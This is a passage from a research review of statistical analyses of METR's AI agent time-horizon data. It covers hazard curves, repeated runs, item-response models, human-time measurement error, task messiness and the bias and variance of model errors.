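For a given 50% horizon, a lower κ means more success on very long tasks and less on very short ones. The third row matches the human success rates that Ord's constant-hazard model could not explain in 2025. Its last entry is 0.04 seconds, which is too short for any human task, so these formulas mean little at the extremes.

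Ord reports that in Hamilton's fits, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the log-logistic curve does. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance, but he regards 99% horizons as deeply uncertain. The choice of curve matters a good deal for forecasting reliable automation, because a factor of twenty is a little over four doublings, which would take about two and a half years at METR's original seven-month doubling time, or a year and a half at 131 days.

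More data of the present kind won't soon show which of the two curves fits better. Hamilton estimated that telling them apart on very easy tasks would take more than 10,000 such tasks, ideally unrelated to one another. The scoring would also have to be almost perfect because, as METR points out, faults in just 2% of tasks would put every model's 99% horizon at zero.

Ord expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a low, human-like κ, because its 50% horizon was excellent but its 80% horizon was ordinary. Hamilton's estimate instead gave it about the same κ as other models and a human-like scale. This puzzled Ord, who suggested that the data for any one model are noisy.

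### How mixed difficulty imitates a falling hazard

κ may not describe the agents themselves, because no agent in METR's data attempts the same task at two lengths. The left end of a success curve comes from short tasks and the right end from different, longer ones. Ord noted in a 2025 footnote to his original essay that if some tasks are easier per minute than others, averaging over them produces a curve with a declining hazard even when the hazard of every task is constant.

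Suppose half of all tasks, whatever their length, have a constant hazard of 1 per hour, and the other half have a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour.

| Human time | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Success overall | Hazard read off the overall curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.55 per hour |
| 1 hour | 37% | 90% | 64% | 0.36 per hour |
| 2 hours | 14% | 82% | 48% | 0.23 per hour |
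| 3 hours | 5% | 74% | 40% | 0.16 per hour |
| 6 hours | 0.2% | 55% | 28% | 0.10 per hour |

The overall hazard starts at 0.55, the average of the two rates. As tasks get longer, the agent fails nearly all of the hard ones, so nearly all remaining successes are on easy ones and the overall curve declines at the easy tasks' rate. By three hours, the overall hazard has fallen to about 0.16 per hour. A Weibull curve drawn through the one-hour and six-hour results would have a κ of about 0.58, close to the value Ord thought typical of AI agents, even though the hazard doesn't fall during any individual task in the example.

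Demographers see the same effect in mortality data. In a population of frail and robust people, the frail die first, so the death rate among the survivors can fall even if no individual's risk falls.

This could also account for some of the gap between models and people. The human curve averages over tasks of different difficulty and people of different ability, and both flatten it. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, as ErnestScribbler suspects, that would keep the human success rate on long tasks higher and lower κ further. People may correct their errors better than agents do, but a κ of 0.37 is therefore weak evidence for it.

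Errors in human completion times have a similar effect. If METR's figure for a task is too low, the task is grouped with shorter ones and lowers their success rate. If the figure is too high, the task raises the success rate among longer ones. METR (2026), in its note on modelling assumptions, expects this noise to push 80% horizons down and the most capable models' 50% horizons up. Both changes make the curve shallower, so the hazard seems to fall faster.

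### Why the curve sets only a minimum

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, worked out exactly how much a success curve leaves open. In Zhao's model, an agent's chance of success on a particular task is

*p* = exp(−*Z* · (*t* / *s*)^*k*)

*Z* is that task's difficulty, which multiplies its total risk. *Z* can vary between tasks in any way, provided that its distribution is the same for short and long tasks. The within-task shape, *k*, is the same for all tasks. The hazard rises during a task if *k* is above 1, stays constant if *k* is 1, and falls if *k* is below 1.

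METR's curve, in Zhao's notation, is

*S*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

where *h* is the 50% horizon. This β is METR's slope divided by ln 2, so it equals 1 when the odds of success halve with each doubling of length.

Zhao proved that this curve is compatible with a within-task shape *k* if and only if *k* is at least as large as β. This is because mixing tasks of different difficulty can only make the curve shallower, so success can fall steeply within each task but gently across the collection if the difficulties are spread widely enough.

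In the simplest case, each task's hazard stays constant over time (*k* = 1). If the hazard *Z* varies across tasks in an exponential distribution with mean 1/*h*, many tasks have a low hazard and a few have a very high one. The average of exp(−*Zt*) over all tasks is then exactly 1 / (1 + *t* / *h*), which is METR's curve with β = 1. Hilton's model, in which a task is as hard as its hardest subtask, gives the same formula. Because these two different accounts of failure lead to identical success curves, collecting more tasks of the same kind would not show which one is right.

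Zhao needs a wider spread of difficulty to reproduce the curve with a larger *k*. Whenever *k* exceeds β, the average of *Z* is infinite, so the collection has to include some tasks vastly harder for the agent than others of the same length. If *k* were smaller than β, the average difficulty would have to be zero. Since difficulty can't be negative, every task would then have zero difficulty, and the agent would never fail.

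The same rule applies to the Weibull curve, with κ in place of β. Hamilton's range of 0.6 to 0.9 therefore gives only lower bounds for *k*, so the hazard could be falling, constant or rising. Zhao also simulated an agent with a constant hazard on tasks of varying difficulty, and a Weibull curve fitted to the results had a κ of 0.53.

The published horizons are enough for a quick check. If the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, β is below 1 and the hazard within tasks could be rising or falling. If it is more than a quarter, β is above 1 and, within this model, the hazard must be rising. The 80% horizons in METR's revised paper are roughly a fifth of the 50% horizons, so for a typical AI model the hazard could be rising, falling or constant.

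For some models, the choice of formula can determine whether an analyst concludes that the hazard rises or falls. In METR's older data, Zhao estimates β at 1.07 for o3 and 1.11 for GPT-5, and both values point to a rising hazard. But around its midpoint, a log-logistic curve with a β of 1.11 is about as steep as a Weibull curve with a κ of 0.8, which Hamilton would have read as a falling hazard.

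### What two runs of the same task reveal

METR has each model attempt most tasks several times, and these repeated runs contain information that the success curve lacks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains the usual way to use them. An evaluator estimates each task's own probability of success from the repeated attempts, and can then ask how often all attempts at a task succeed, as well as how often one does.

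According to Fithian, 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, each by one model on one task, were either all successes or all failures. If each run succeeded independently with the probability that the success curve gives for a task of that length, only about 60% of the sets would have had such uniform results. Tasks that take people equally long therefore differ a great deal in difficulty for any given model.

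Zhao used this agreement to measure *k*. If the chance of completing a task once is exp(−*Z* · (*t* / *s*)^*k*), the chance of completing it in both of two independent runs is the square of that, which doubles the quantity in the exponent. Making the task 2^(1/*k*) times as long has the same effect, so the chance that both runs succeed at length *t* equals the chance that one run succeeds at length 2^(1/*k*) · *t*. Plotted against log₂(*t*), the curve for double successes is the single-run curve shifted left by 1/*k*. The difficulty *Z* doesn't affect this comparison because both runs face the same task.

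If the hazard is constant, two one-hour runs carry the same risk as one two-hour run, so the shift is one doubling. If the hazard rises during a task, the second hour of a run is riskier than the first, so two one-hour runs are safer than one two-hour run and the shift is less than one doubling. If the hazard falls, the shift is more than one doubling.

In the example with hard and easy tasks, a single run at a one-hour task succeeds 64% of the time. Squaring that gives about 40%, but the agent actually succeeds twice in a row 48% of the time, because a task it has completed once is probably one of the easy ones. The table gives the same 48% for a single run at a two-hour task. The shift is exactly one doubling in task length, so the method correctly gives a constant hazard within each task, even though the overall curve seemed to show a falling one.

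Part of the result holds without the Weibull formula. Zhao showed that if the average hazard up to each point in a task never increases as the task goes on, the shift is at least one. A shift reliably below one is therefore evidence against both a constant and a steadily falling hazard, but a shift above one would not prove that the hazard falls everywhere.

### The reanalysis of METR's runs

Zhao applied the test to two datasets published by METR. The older has 170 tasks and 41,629 runs, and the newer has 228 tasks and 24,008 runs. They share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs, so they are not independent checks on each other. After excluding models with too few repeated tasks, Zhao had 33 models in the older dataset and 20 in the newer. For each model, Zhao fitted the kind of curve METR uses to the single-run success rates, then found the shift that best matched the rate of double successes.

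No model in either release showed a falling hazard. Zhao repeated the main analysis in many variations, changing the tasks, the weights and the treatment of faulty runs, and no 95% interval for 1/*k* was entirely above 1. Many of the intervals include 1, and Zhao describes the result as a failure to detect a falling hazard, which is weaker than evidence that there isn't one.

The stronger result is for the five leading models in the older release, those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes in Zhao's fits. The figures below compare runs that METR launched at different times.

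| Model | Shift, 1/*k* (95% interval) | Implied *k* | Two successes are as likely as one success on a task this much longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard, for comparison | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0.38 (0.20–0.76) | 2.7 | 30% |
| o3 | 0.39 (0.17–0.76) | 2.6 | 31% |
| GPT-5 | 0.30 (0.12–0.54) | 3.3 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.43 (0.16–0.79) | 2.3 | 35% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.24 (0.03–0.61) | 4.1 | 18% |

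All five intervals lie below 1, so *k* is above 1 for all five models. GPT-5 is as likely to complete a task twice in a row as it is to complete a single attempt at a task that takes people 23% longer. If the hazard were constant, the longer task would have to take people twice as long as the first.

An earlier analysis of the same runs by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría gave a similar result. The task length at which a model has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four of four attempts was on average about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than its ordinary 50% horizon. Under a constant hazard, it would be four times shorter. Zhao calculates that the observed ratio corresponds to a 1/*k* of a little over 0.6, or a *k* of about 1.6.

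Zhao's model also predicts that three successes in a row should shift the curve 1.58 times as much as two. The two estimates disagreed significantly for 5 of 20 models in the newer release and 3 of 31 in the older one, none of which were among the older release's five leading models. Zhao's model therefore describes most agents' runs reasonably well, but clearly not all.

Researchers can't test people with repeated runs of the same task, because people remember their earlier attempts. Whether a person's risk of failure falls during a task is still unknown.

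### Correlated runs and uncertain human times

The method assumes that two runs of the same task are independent once the task's difficulty is accounted for. If METR launches several runs together and a server fault ruins all of them, their results agree for a reason unrelated to the task. The same happens if the model gives nearly identical output each time. This extra agreement makes the shift too small and *k* too large, so it could make the hazard appear to rise.

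As the main precaution, Zhao grouped runs into batches by start time and compared only runs from different batches. The results for the five leading models in the older release still hold in this comparison. In the newer release, only five of the ten leading models had enough runs in separate batches. Three of these had intervals entirely below one, while the intervals for Claude 4 Opus and Claude Opus 4.6 extended slightly above it.

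Zhao also looked for extra agreement within batches and found none on average, but the test was weak. In simulations with a true extra correlation of 0.1, the test detected it at most 13% of the time. For the leading models in the older release, a correlation would have to be between about 0.57 and 0.77 to overturn the result, and the test couldn't exclude one that large. Comparing batches also can't detect a fault that affects every batch alike.

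The human times are a bigger worry for the newer release. According to Fithian, 29% of its tasks have only an expert's estimate of the human time, including most of the longest tasks, which matter most for leading models. Nine of the ten leading models in the newer release had intervals below one using all tasks, but none did using only tasks that METR had timed people on. In the older release, three out of five still did with the same restriction.

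Smaller samples widen the intervals, but the estimates also moved. Across all eligible models in the newer release, the median shift was 0.66 for all tasks, 0.78 for timed tasks only and 0.98 for tasks with estimated times only. Both subsets are closer to a constant hazard than the full set. Zhao suggests that the mix of tasks may change with length or that errors in the human times may differ between the groups, but could not establish either explanation.

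Ordinary random error in the human times would work in the opposite direction. It flattens the success curve, so the curve has to move further to match the double successes. This inflates the shift and hides a rising hazard. When Zhao applied a rough correction using METR's estimate of the noise, the median shift for leading models fell from 0.52 to 0.43 in the newer release and from 0.39 to 0.34 in the older one. These lower values would strengthen the case for a rising hazard. But the correction assumes that the expert's figures scatter around the true times. If the true times scatter around the expert's figures instead, no correction is needed, and the outcomes of the runs can't show which kind of error is present.

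The estimate also assumes that difficulty varies as much among long tasks as among short ones, which seems doubtful in a collection whose long tasks often need specialised knowledge. If METR reran some kinds of task more often than others, the sample would be skewed. The estimate also depends on METR's curve having the right shape. When Zhao dropped that assumption, all the intervals included 1 and were too wide to be informative. Zhao also did not adjust for the large number of intervals calculated.

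### Two readings of a rising hazard

If the estimates for the five leading models are right, a *k* above 1 could still have two explanations. The hazard may rise during a run because errors compound. Or tasks may get harder faster than the time people need for them grows, in which case long tasks are riskier from the first minute and the hazard need not rise during the run.

The first reading also assumes that a task that takes a person two hours behaves like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. METR's data can't show whether this is true.

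Records of individual runs give the first reading some support. Wang and colleagues cite repeated runs on Toolathlon, a test of agents that use software tools. After an agent's action departed from the standard solution, the next action was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it too, controlling for the model and the task. They also cite a coding agent running on GPT-4 whose edits to a program eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. This second comparison has the same weakness as the success curve, because difficult edits are more likely both to fail at first and to fail again. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports a hazard that accelerates from step to step, and recommends planning for less than a constant step accuracy would predict, but it measures hazard over the agent's steps rather than over human time.

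The second reading looks at least as plausible because the estimates are so large. At *k* = 3, doubling the length of a task multiplies its total risk by eight. An agent with a 90% chance of success on a task would have a 43% chance if the task were twice as long, compared with 81% under a constant hazard. Errors would have to compound very strongly to cause that drop on their own. In *APIFlow-Bench*, agents also did better on chains of tasks than independent failures would predict, whereas a rising hazard would make them do worse. However, that benchmark's scoring overlooked some failures.

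The estimate of *k* also depends on factors that have little to do with time. Suppose an agent always solves tasks whose method it knows and never solves the others, and longer tasks more often require a method it lacks. Two runs then succeed exactly as often as one, so the shift is zero and *k* is infinite, even though no risk builds up during any run. GPT-5's results on tasks near its horizon partly fit this pattern. A high *k* may therefore mean that the time a task takes humans only loosely measures what makes it hard for a model.

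The finding that *k* exceeds 1 is thus stronger evidence against a falling hazard than for agents deteriorating as they work. Developers could save progress and restart the agent with a clean record, which should help if errors compound but would do little if the agent doesn't know how to solve the problem.

### Different levels of the same data

Pranay Mahendrakar's October 2026 preprint, *Three hazards under one horizon*, argues that the rival accounts are compatible. According to its subtitle, accounts based on a constant hazard, degrading steps and the log-logistic curve "describe different levels of the same data".

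An agent's error rate per step can rise during a task even though its hazard is constant within each task and falls across a collection of tasks. Suppose an agent makes errors twice as often per step late in a task as it does early on, but people take twice as long over each late step. Its hazard per minute of human time then stays constant. If that constant varies between tasks according to the exponential distribution described above, the whole collection has METR's log-logistic curve, and its hazard falls over time.

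Mahendrakar also argues that the choice between accounts barely affects the trend in 50% horizons but affects every forecast of high reliability. The calculations above support this, because all the curves for a given model pass close to the same 50% point and so give similar doubling times, but their 99% horizons can differ by a factor of twenty. According to Zhao, Mahendrakar recommends that evaluators publish how success rates from repeated attempts are distributed across tasks. This would make it possible to distinguish between models that have the same 50% horizon but differ in other ways.

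### Observing one task at several lengths

Repeated runs can't separate compounding errors from growing difficulty if every task has only one length. Zhao proposes creating nested versions of the same task, where each version is the opening part of the next longer one, and running each version several times. Researchers have lengthened single tasks in controlled experiments, but METR's collection contains nothing of this kind.

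An evaluator might take an eight-hour programming project and have a program score the work at the points a person would reach after one, two and four hours. If 90% of runs are still sound at the one-hour point, 81% should be sound at the two-hour point if the hazard is constant. A result of 87% would mean the hazard was falling, and 70% would mean it was rising. Differences between tasks could not explain either result, because every run would be on the same task.

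Differences between runs could still make the average hazard fall, even if no individual run becomes safer. Wang and colleagues distinguish the hazard averaged over runs that have survived to a given point from the hazard of a run with a particular history. If a tenth of runs misread the instructions and fail in the first hour, the average hazard drops afterwards because those runs are gone. To tell the two apart, an evaluator would need to record which errors came before each scoring point, and could also plant errors in randomly chosen runs, as Zhao suggests. Random planting would be equally likely to affect runs that were going well or badly, so any extra failures afterwards would be due to the planted error.

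## Statistical models that separate difficulty, length and chance

METR's collection has no nested tasks, but its existing runs contain information that a separate success curve for each model cannot use. Because many models attempted the same tasks, a statistician can check whether a task that most models fail is simply long or is harder than others of its length, and whether the same model fails it every time. Item-response models, which educational testers have used since the 1960s, are built for this kind of data.

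### How an item-response model works

An item-response model estimates the ability of every test-taker and the difficulty of every question together, from the record of who got what right. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, each test-taker has one number and each question has one number:

logit *p* = ability − difficulty

Suppose two AI models each attempt three tasks many times, and all three tasks take people an hour.

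| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 88% | 50% | 12% | 50% |
| Model B | 95% | 73% | 27% | 65% |

In logits, Model A scores 2, 0 and −2, and Model B scores 3, 1 and −1. Model B is one point higher on every task, so its ability is one point higher. Only differences matter, so we can set Model A's ability to 0. Model B's ability is then 1, and the task difficulties are −2, 0 and 2.

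The method is most useful when the data have gaps. If Model A had attempted only the first two tasks and Model B only the last two, their averages would be 69% and 50%, and Model A would look stronger even though it is weaker. But both models attempted Task 2, and their results on it put Model B one point ahead. The item-response model can use this to predict that Model B would succeed on Task 1 about 95% of the time.

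For METR's method, Kwa and colleagues used the same kind of equation but replaced difficulty with the time a task takes humans, instead of estimating difficulty from the models' results. All three tasks in the example take an hour, so METR's curve would give Model A a 50% chance of success on each, which is right on average but badly wrong for Tasks 1 and 3.

### Converting human time into difficulty

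Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, combined the two approaches in October 2026, using METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They gave each task its own difficulty, θ, and let human time predict it:

logit *p* = α − β · θ

θ = *f*(log₂ *t*) + family effect + task effect

Here α is the model's ability, β is a slope that all the models share, and the function *f* converts human time into difficulty. METR's method assumes that *f* is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian instead used a spline, a smooth curve made of short pieces joined end to end, and required only that it never decrease. METR had earlier tried a separate spline for each model, but this did not improve its predictions. Nguyen and Fithian think their result differed because they used one curve for all the models.

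The family effect is needed because METR's tasks fall into 79 families of similar tasks, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes. A model that can't build a small crossword probably can't build a large one, so the two results are not independent evidence. The task effect covers whatever else makes a task harder or easier than expected for its length.

Nguyen and Fithian add another term to handle repeated runs. It lets the chance of success vary between pairs of model and task. A model may happen to have learned the trick that a particular task needs, and its runs of that task will then agree more than its general ability and the task's general difficulty would predict. Runs within a pair are therefore correlated and carry less information than independent runs. If the correlation were 0.5, six runs of one task would give about as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

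The fitted difficulty curve *f* is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. A model's 50% horizon is the human time at which *f* equals α/β, so where *f* is flat, a small gain in ability raises the horizon by many minutes. A model with a 15-minute horizon is therefore only slightly more likely to succeed than one with a 4-minute horizon, whatever the length of the task. The flat stretch could be specific to METR's tasks, since the fit used no others.

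The new horizon estimates differ from METR's mainly for six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. Some of the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the new success curves are nearly the same as METR's.

To test whether the spline's extra flexibility improved predictions, Nguyen and Fithian divided the task families into five groups, fitted their equations to four, and predicted the results in the fifth, repeating this until each group had been left out once. They scored the predictions in four ways, including the average squared error and how well the predicted horizons separated successes from failures. They also weighted the tasks in three ways, and the spline predicted better than the straight line in all 12 resulting comparisons. Most of the gain came from models in the middle of the range, and for most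 individual models the difference was too small to distinguish from noise.

Nguyen and Fithian rescaled each model's ability, α, to fit on METR's chart. The results matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match), more closely than the horizons Nguyen and Fithian had estimated themselves. METR's chart may therefore be a better measure of general ability than of the length of task, in human time, that each model can manage. Epoch AI's capabilities index reports ability on an abstract scale, without converting it to hours.

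### Two meanings of an 80% horizon

Differences in difficulty between tasks of equal length matter most at high success rates. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted a similar model to METR's data and found that a task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length was as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long. At two standard deviations, the multiple was about 23.

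An 80% horizon can mean two things. The typical horizon is the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which it succeeds on 80% of attempts at randomly chosen tasks of that length.

The three tasks in the example show why the two differ. A model with a 50% chance on the middle task has an 88% chance on the easy one and a 12% chance on the hard one, which still averages 50%. A model with an 80% chance on the middle task has a 97% chance on the easy one and a 35% chance on the hard one, which averages only 71%. The average falls below 80% because success on the easy task can be at most 20 points higher than that, while success on the hard task is 45 points lower. To average 80%, the model needs an 89% chance on the middle task, so the tasks must be shorter.

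In Moss's fit, the typical and marginal horizons at 80% success differed by roughly an order of magnitude. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical horizon was 21 minutes and the marginal one was 0.8 minutes, while METR had reported 15 minutes. The marginal horizon is the relevant one when deciding whether to give a model a job that might be unusually hard. Even the marginal horizon at 80% may not be strict enough, since METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) notes that some jobs need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating.

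Moss at first took METR's figure to be the typical horizon, which would have made it far too optimistic. Thomas Kwa of METR replied that METR fits its curve to all runs of all tasks at each length, including hard ones, so the figure is closer to the marginal horizon. Moss accepted that the original description was wrong. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar statistical model, which gave marginal 80% horizons about twice METR's for recent AI models. Barry suspected that Moss's horizons were so short because Moss had pooled tasks that METR had timed with tasks that had only an expert's estimate, so errors in the estimates looked like differences in difficulty.

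The order-of-magnitude difference is therefore between two definitions within one statistical model, and is not a measured error in METR's numbers. Moss thinks that estimates of 80% horizons currently depend heavily on the statistician's starting assumptions. Two careful analyses support this view, as one gives estimates above METR's figure and the other gives estimates below it.

### Growth paths that fit equally well

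METR estimates each model's horizon first and then fits a trend line to the results. Moss did both at once and tried four paths for ability over time: a straight line (which means exponential growth in horizons), two curves that speed up, and one that levels off. All four fitted the data about equally well, with an average squared error of 0.067.

In the forecasts, models almost never reach a one-month horizon on the levelling-off path, but they always do eventually on the other three. Kwa objected that results going back to 2019 would probably favour the straight line or a slightly faster curve. Moss then added METR's older data, and the four paths still fitted about equally well.

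METR gives two reasons for not drawing a curve that levels off. Growth shows no sign of slowing, and the early part of such a curve looks like an exponential, so tiny changes in the data would produce very different ceilings. This sensitivity is a good reason not to publish a ceiling, but it also supports Moss's point, because the same data can't rule a ceiling out. Forecasters have to choose a path on other grounds, such as what is likely to happen to the inputs to training.

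### How much the modelling choices matter

In March 2026, Barry tested how far METR's own results depend on choices that a reasonable analyst might have made differently. METR published the estimates, which apply to recent models:

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on 50% horizon | Effect on 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks the collection contains | Often a factor of two either way | Not given separately |
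| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
| Leaving out publicly available tasks | Small, but 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 | Lower for most recent models |
| Errors in human times | Perhaps 30% lower for leading models (0–60%) | Perhaps 20% higher (0–50%) |

The choice of tasks matters most. Without the public tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all of the drop came from a few RE-Bench problems, including one that Claude Opus 4.5 had never solved and Opus 4.6 solved every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry suspects that the model is simply good at this kind of optimisation problem. More tasks would reduce the uncertainty. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), enlarging the task collection cut the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times its estimated horizon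 to 2.3 times.

METR's curve can also give a model a shorter 50% horizon when its results improve. Barry changed Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there make the best-fitting curve shallower. A shallower curve reaches 50% later, and the collection has no tasks beyond 30 hours to pull down its predictions for long tasks. Removing the short failures made the curve steeper, which shortened the 50% horizon and nearly doubled the 80% horizon.

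Barry compared about a dozen kinds of curve by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting the results for that family. METR's usual curve with one slope for all models predicted best, which suggests much of the apparent difference in slope between models is noise. With a shared slope, the 50% and 80% horizons must double at exactly the same rate.

Errors in the human times are harder to remove. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are probably shorter than measured, because the highest values in noisy data are usually too high. To estimate the effect, Barry added more noise to the times, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours 38 minutes with METR's usual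 curve and 7 hours 51 minutes with a shared slope. The agreement is encouraging, but the correction is rough, because adding as much noise as the data already contain sometimes had no effect on the horizon and sometimes more than doubled it.

### Are failures systematic or random?

An agent that failed by chance may succeed if it is run again, but one that failed for a systematic reason will keep failing until something about the agent or the task changes.

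Tasks near GPT-5's horizon split about evenly into those it always solved, those it never solved and those it sometimes solved. If it succeeded half the time on the tasks it sometimes solved, two thirds of its failures were on tasks it never solved. A second attempt would have succeeded after half of the remaining failures, or about one in six of all failures. If GPT-5 had instead had an even chance on every task, a second attempt would have succeeded after half of all failures.

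Six runs are too few to show that a model always or never solves a task, though. A model with a 90% chance of solving a task will solve it in all six runs more than half the time. With more runs, some of the tasks that looked certain or impossible would probably show mixed results.

Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of run sets were unanimous, which also suggests that results are mostly systematic. The evidence from Merlet Echavarría's horizon for four successes in a row is more mixed. Zhao reports that this horizon is about 2.3 times shorter than the ordinary one. If models always or never solved each task, the two horizons would be equal. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard and runs were independent, a model would need an 84% chance on each attempt to succeed four times in a row half the time. On a curve where the odds of success halve with each doubling of task length, its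 horizon would then be 5.3 times shorter. The measured ratio is about halfway between these two cases on a log scale.

Some causes of systematic failure are common to all models. Kwa and colleagues calculated how far each model's success on each task was above or below what the task's length predicted. These differences had an average correlation of 0.40 between models, so a task that was unexpectedly hard for one model was often unexpectedly hard for others too. The rest of the variation in these differences comes from chance and from the strengths and weaknesses of particular models.

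Agents have been less consistent in other tests. *New Paper: Towards a science of AI agent reliability* describes tests on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service, in which agents attempted each task five times with the instructions reworded. Agents that could solve a task often solved it on only some attempts, and over 18 months their accuracy improved substantially but their reliability only modestly. Princeton's *Key Findings* adds that agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but in varying order. These results are compatible with METR's because rewording the instructions adds a source of variation that METR's repeated runs lack.

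### Bias and variance in models' errors

The most detailed attempt to separate consistent from inconsistent failure comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They wanted to know whether highly capable AI would fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. To measure this, they divided error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. The share of total error that comes from variance is called "error-incoherence".

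The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, with at least 30 attempts at each question in the main experiments. The questions came from GPQA (difficult science), MMLU (general knowledge) and question sets about AI safety. To test agents, they used the 500 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified and allowed up to 250 messages and an hour per attempt. They recorded which of each problem's automatic tests the agent's code passed.

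If the code for a programming problem passes a test in a share *p* of runs, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). These add up to 1 − *p*, so variance's share of the error is *p*. Over many tests, error-incoherence is therefore the chance that a randomly chosen failure would have been a pass in another run. The same calculation on whole tasks gives the one in six above for GPT-5 near its horizon.

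In every setting, error-incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning or the number of actions they took. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. When they split each question's attempts at the median length, the longer half was much more inconsistent but about as accurate.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were as inconsistent as those of smaller models or more so, though this result was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner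 than they learned to reach it reliably.

Averaging several attempts reduces variance but not bias. Hägele and colleagues drew 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias did not change. If bias and variance start out equal, averaging 32 answers removes nearly half of the error. An agent working on a real system usually can't average attempts this way, because it can't undo its actions and start again.

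Critics object mainly to the conclusions. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* notes that error-incoherence is a proportion, so a model that is almost always right can score very high on it, while a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer counts as perfectly coherent. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments, which sort questions by reasoning length, don't show why inconsistency rises. Comparing attempts at the same question controls for differences in difficulty between questions, but cause and effect could still go either way, because a long run gives chance errors more time to accumulate and a run that has already gone wrong takes longer.

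The evidence partly supports the random-failure hypothesis for long tasks. Chance plays a larger part in failures as models do more work, but that doesn't mean it causes most failures on long tasks. In METR's data, most failures near the horizon seem to repeat.

### Messiness

Some of the repeated failures have recognisable features. Kwa and colleagues checked the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for 16 properties that they thought made real work harder than their tests, such as a novel situation, a limited resource, or a need to coordinate in real time. A task's messiness score is the number of these properties it has.

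On HCAST tasks, each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8% lower than the task's length predicted. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that length did not (R² = 0.251). In an item-response model, it would be a second predictor of difficulty, alongside human time. METR leaves it out of its headline curve. Barry considers it a reasonable addition, but one that would require rebuilding METR's statistical model.

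The tasks cover only the tidy end of the range, with an average score of 3.2 and none above 8. Kwa and colleagues would give "write a good research paper" between 9 and 15, and these tasks can't show whether the penalty stays at 8% per point at scores that high. METR also already expected these properties to trouble agents, so the result is more a test of its intuitions than a search for the true causes.

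Models succeeded less often on messier tasks, but messiness did not slow their progress. On tasks under an hour long, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between early 2023 and 2025 for both the messier and the tidier half of these tasks.

### What happens to the growth trend

Most of these corrections change the level of the trend much more than its slope. Tasks that are unexpectedly hard tend to be hard for every model, so including too many of them lowers all the horizons together. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the growth rate than in any single model's horizon. The choice between typical and marginal 80% horizons has a similar effect. In one of Moss's scenarios, which has faster-than-exponential growth, the choice moves the date when models can complete 125-year tasks by only ten months, from June 2030 to April 2031.

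Barry's correction for errors in human times is an exception. It makes recent growth look slower because it lowers the newest models' horizons but barely affects models before Claude Opus 4.5. The effect is modest, because cutting Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40% equals two to three months of progress at a 131-day doubling time.

The exponential trend still holds in Nguyen and Fithian's analysis. They didn't use release dates in their fit, and they don't dispute the growth that appears when they plot their estimates against those dates. But their results change how to interpret a doubling, because horizons grew faster than ability between 2 and 30 minutes.

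Nobody knows how difficulty changes with human completion time beyond 30 hours, the upper limit of METR's 228 tasks. If difficulty levels off again past that point, a modest gain in ability could lengthen models' horizons from days to weeks. If it rises more steeply, horizons could stall even while ability keeps rising at the same rate.

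## Experiments that lengthen the same task

The long tasks in METR's collection differ from the short ones in more than length. To isolate the effect of length, several research groups have taken one kind of work, changed only the number of steps, and scored the model's answer at every step. If each step is the same small sum, the eightieth is no harder in itself than the second. Any fall in accuracy must come from something that builds up during the run, such as a longer context, the model's own errors or a growing amount to remember. The analysis doesn't use human completion times, so mistakes in measuring them can't distort the result. Experimenters can also change one thing partway through a run and observe the effect.

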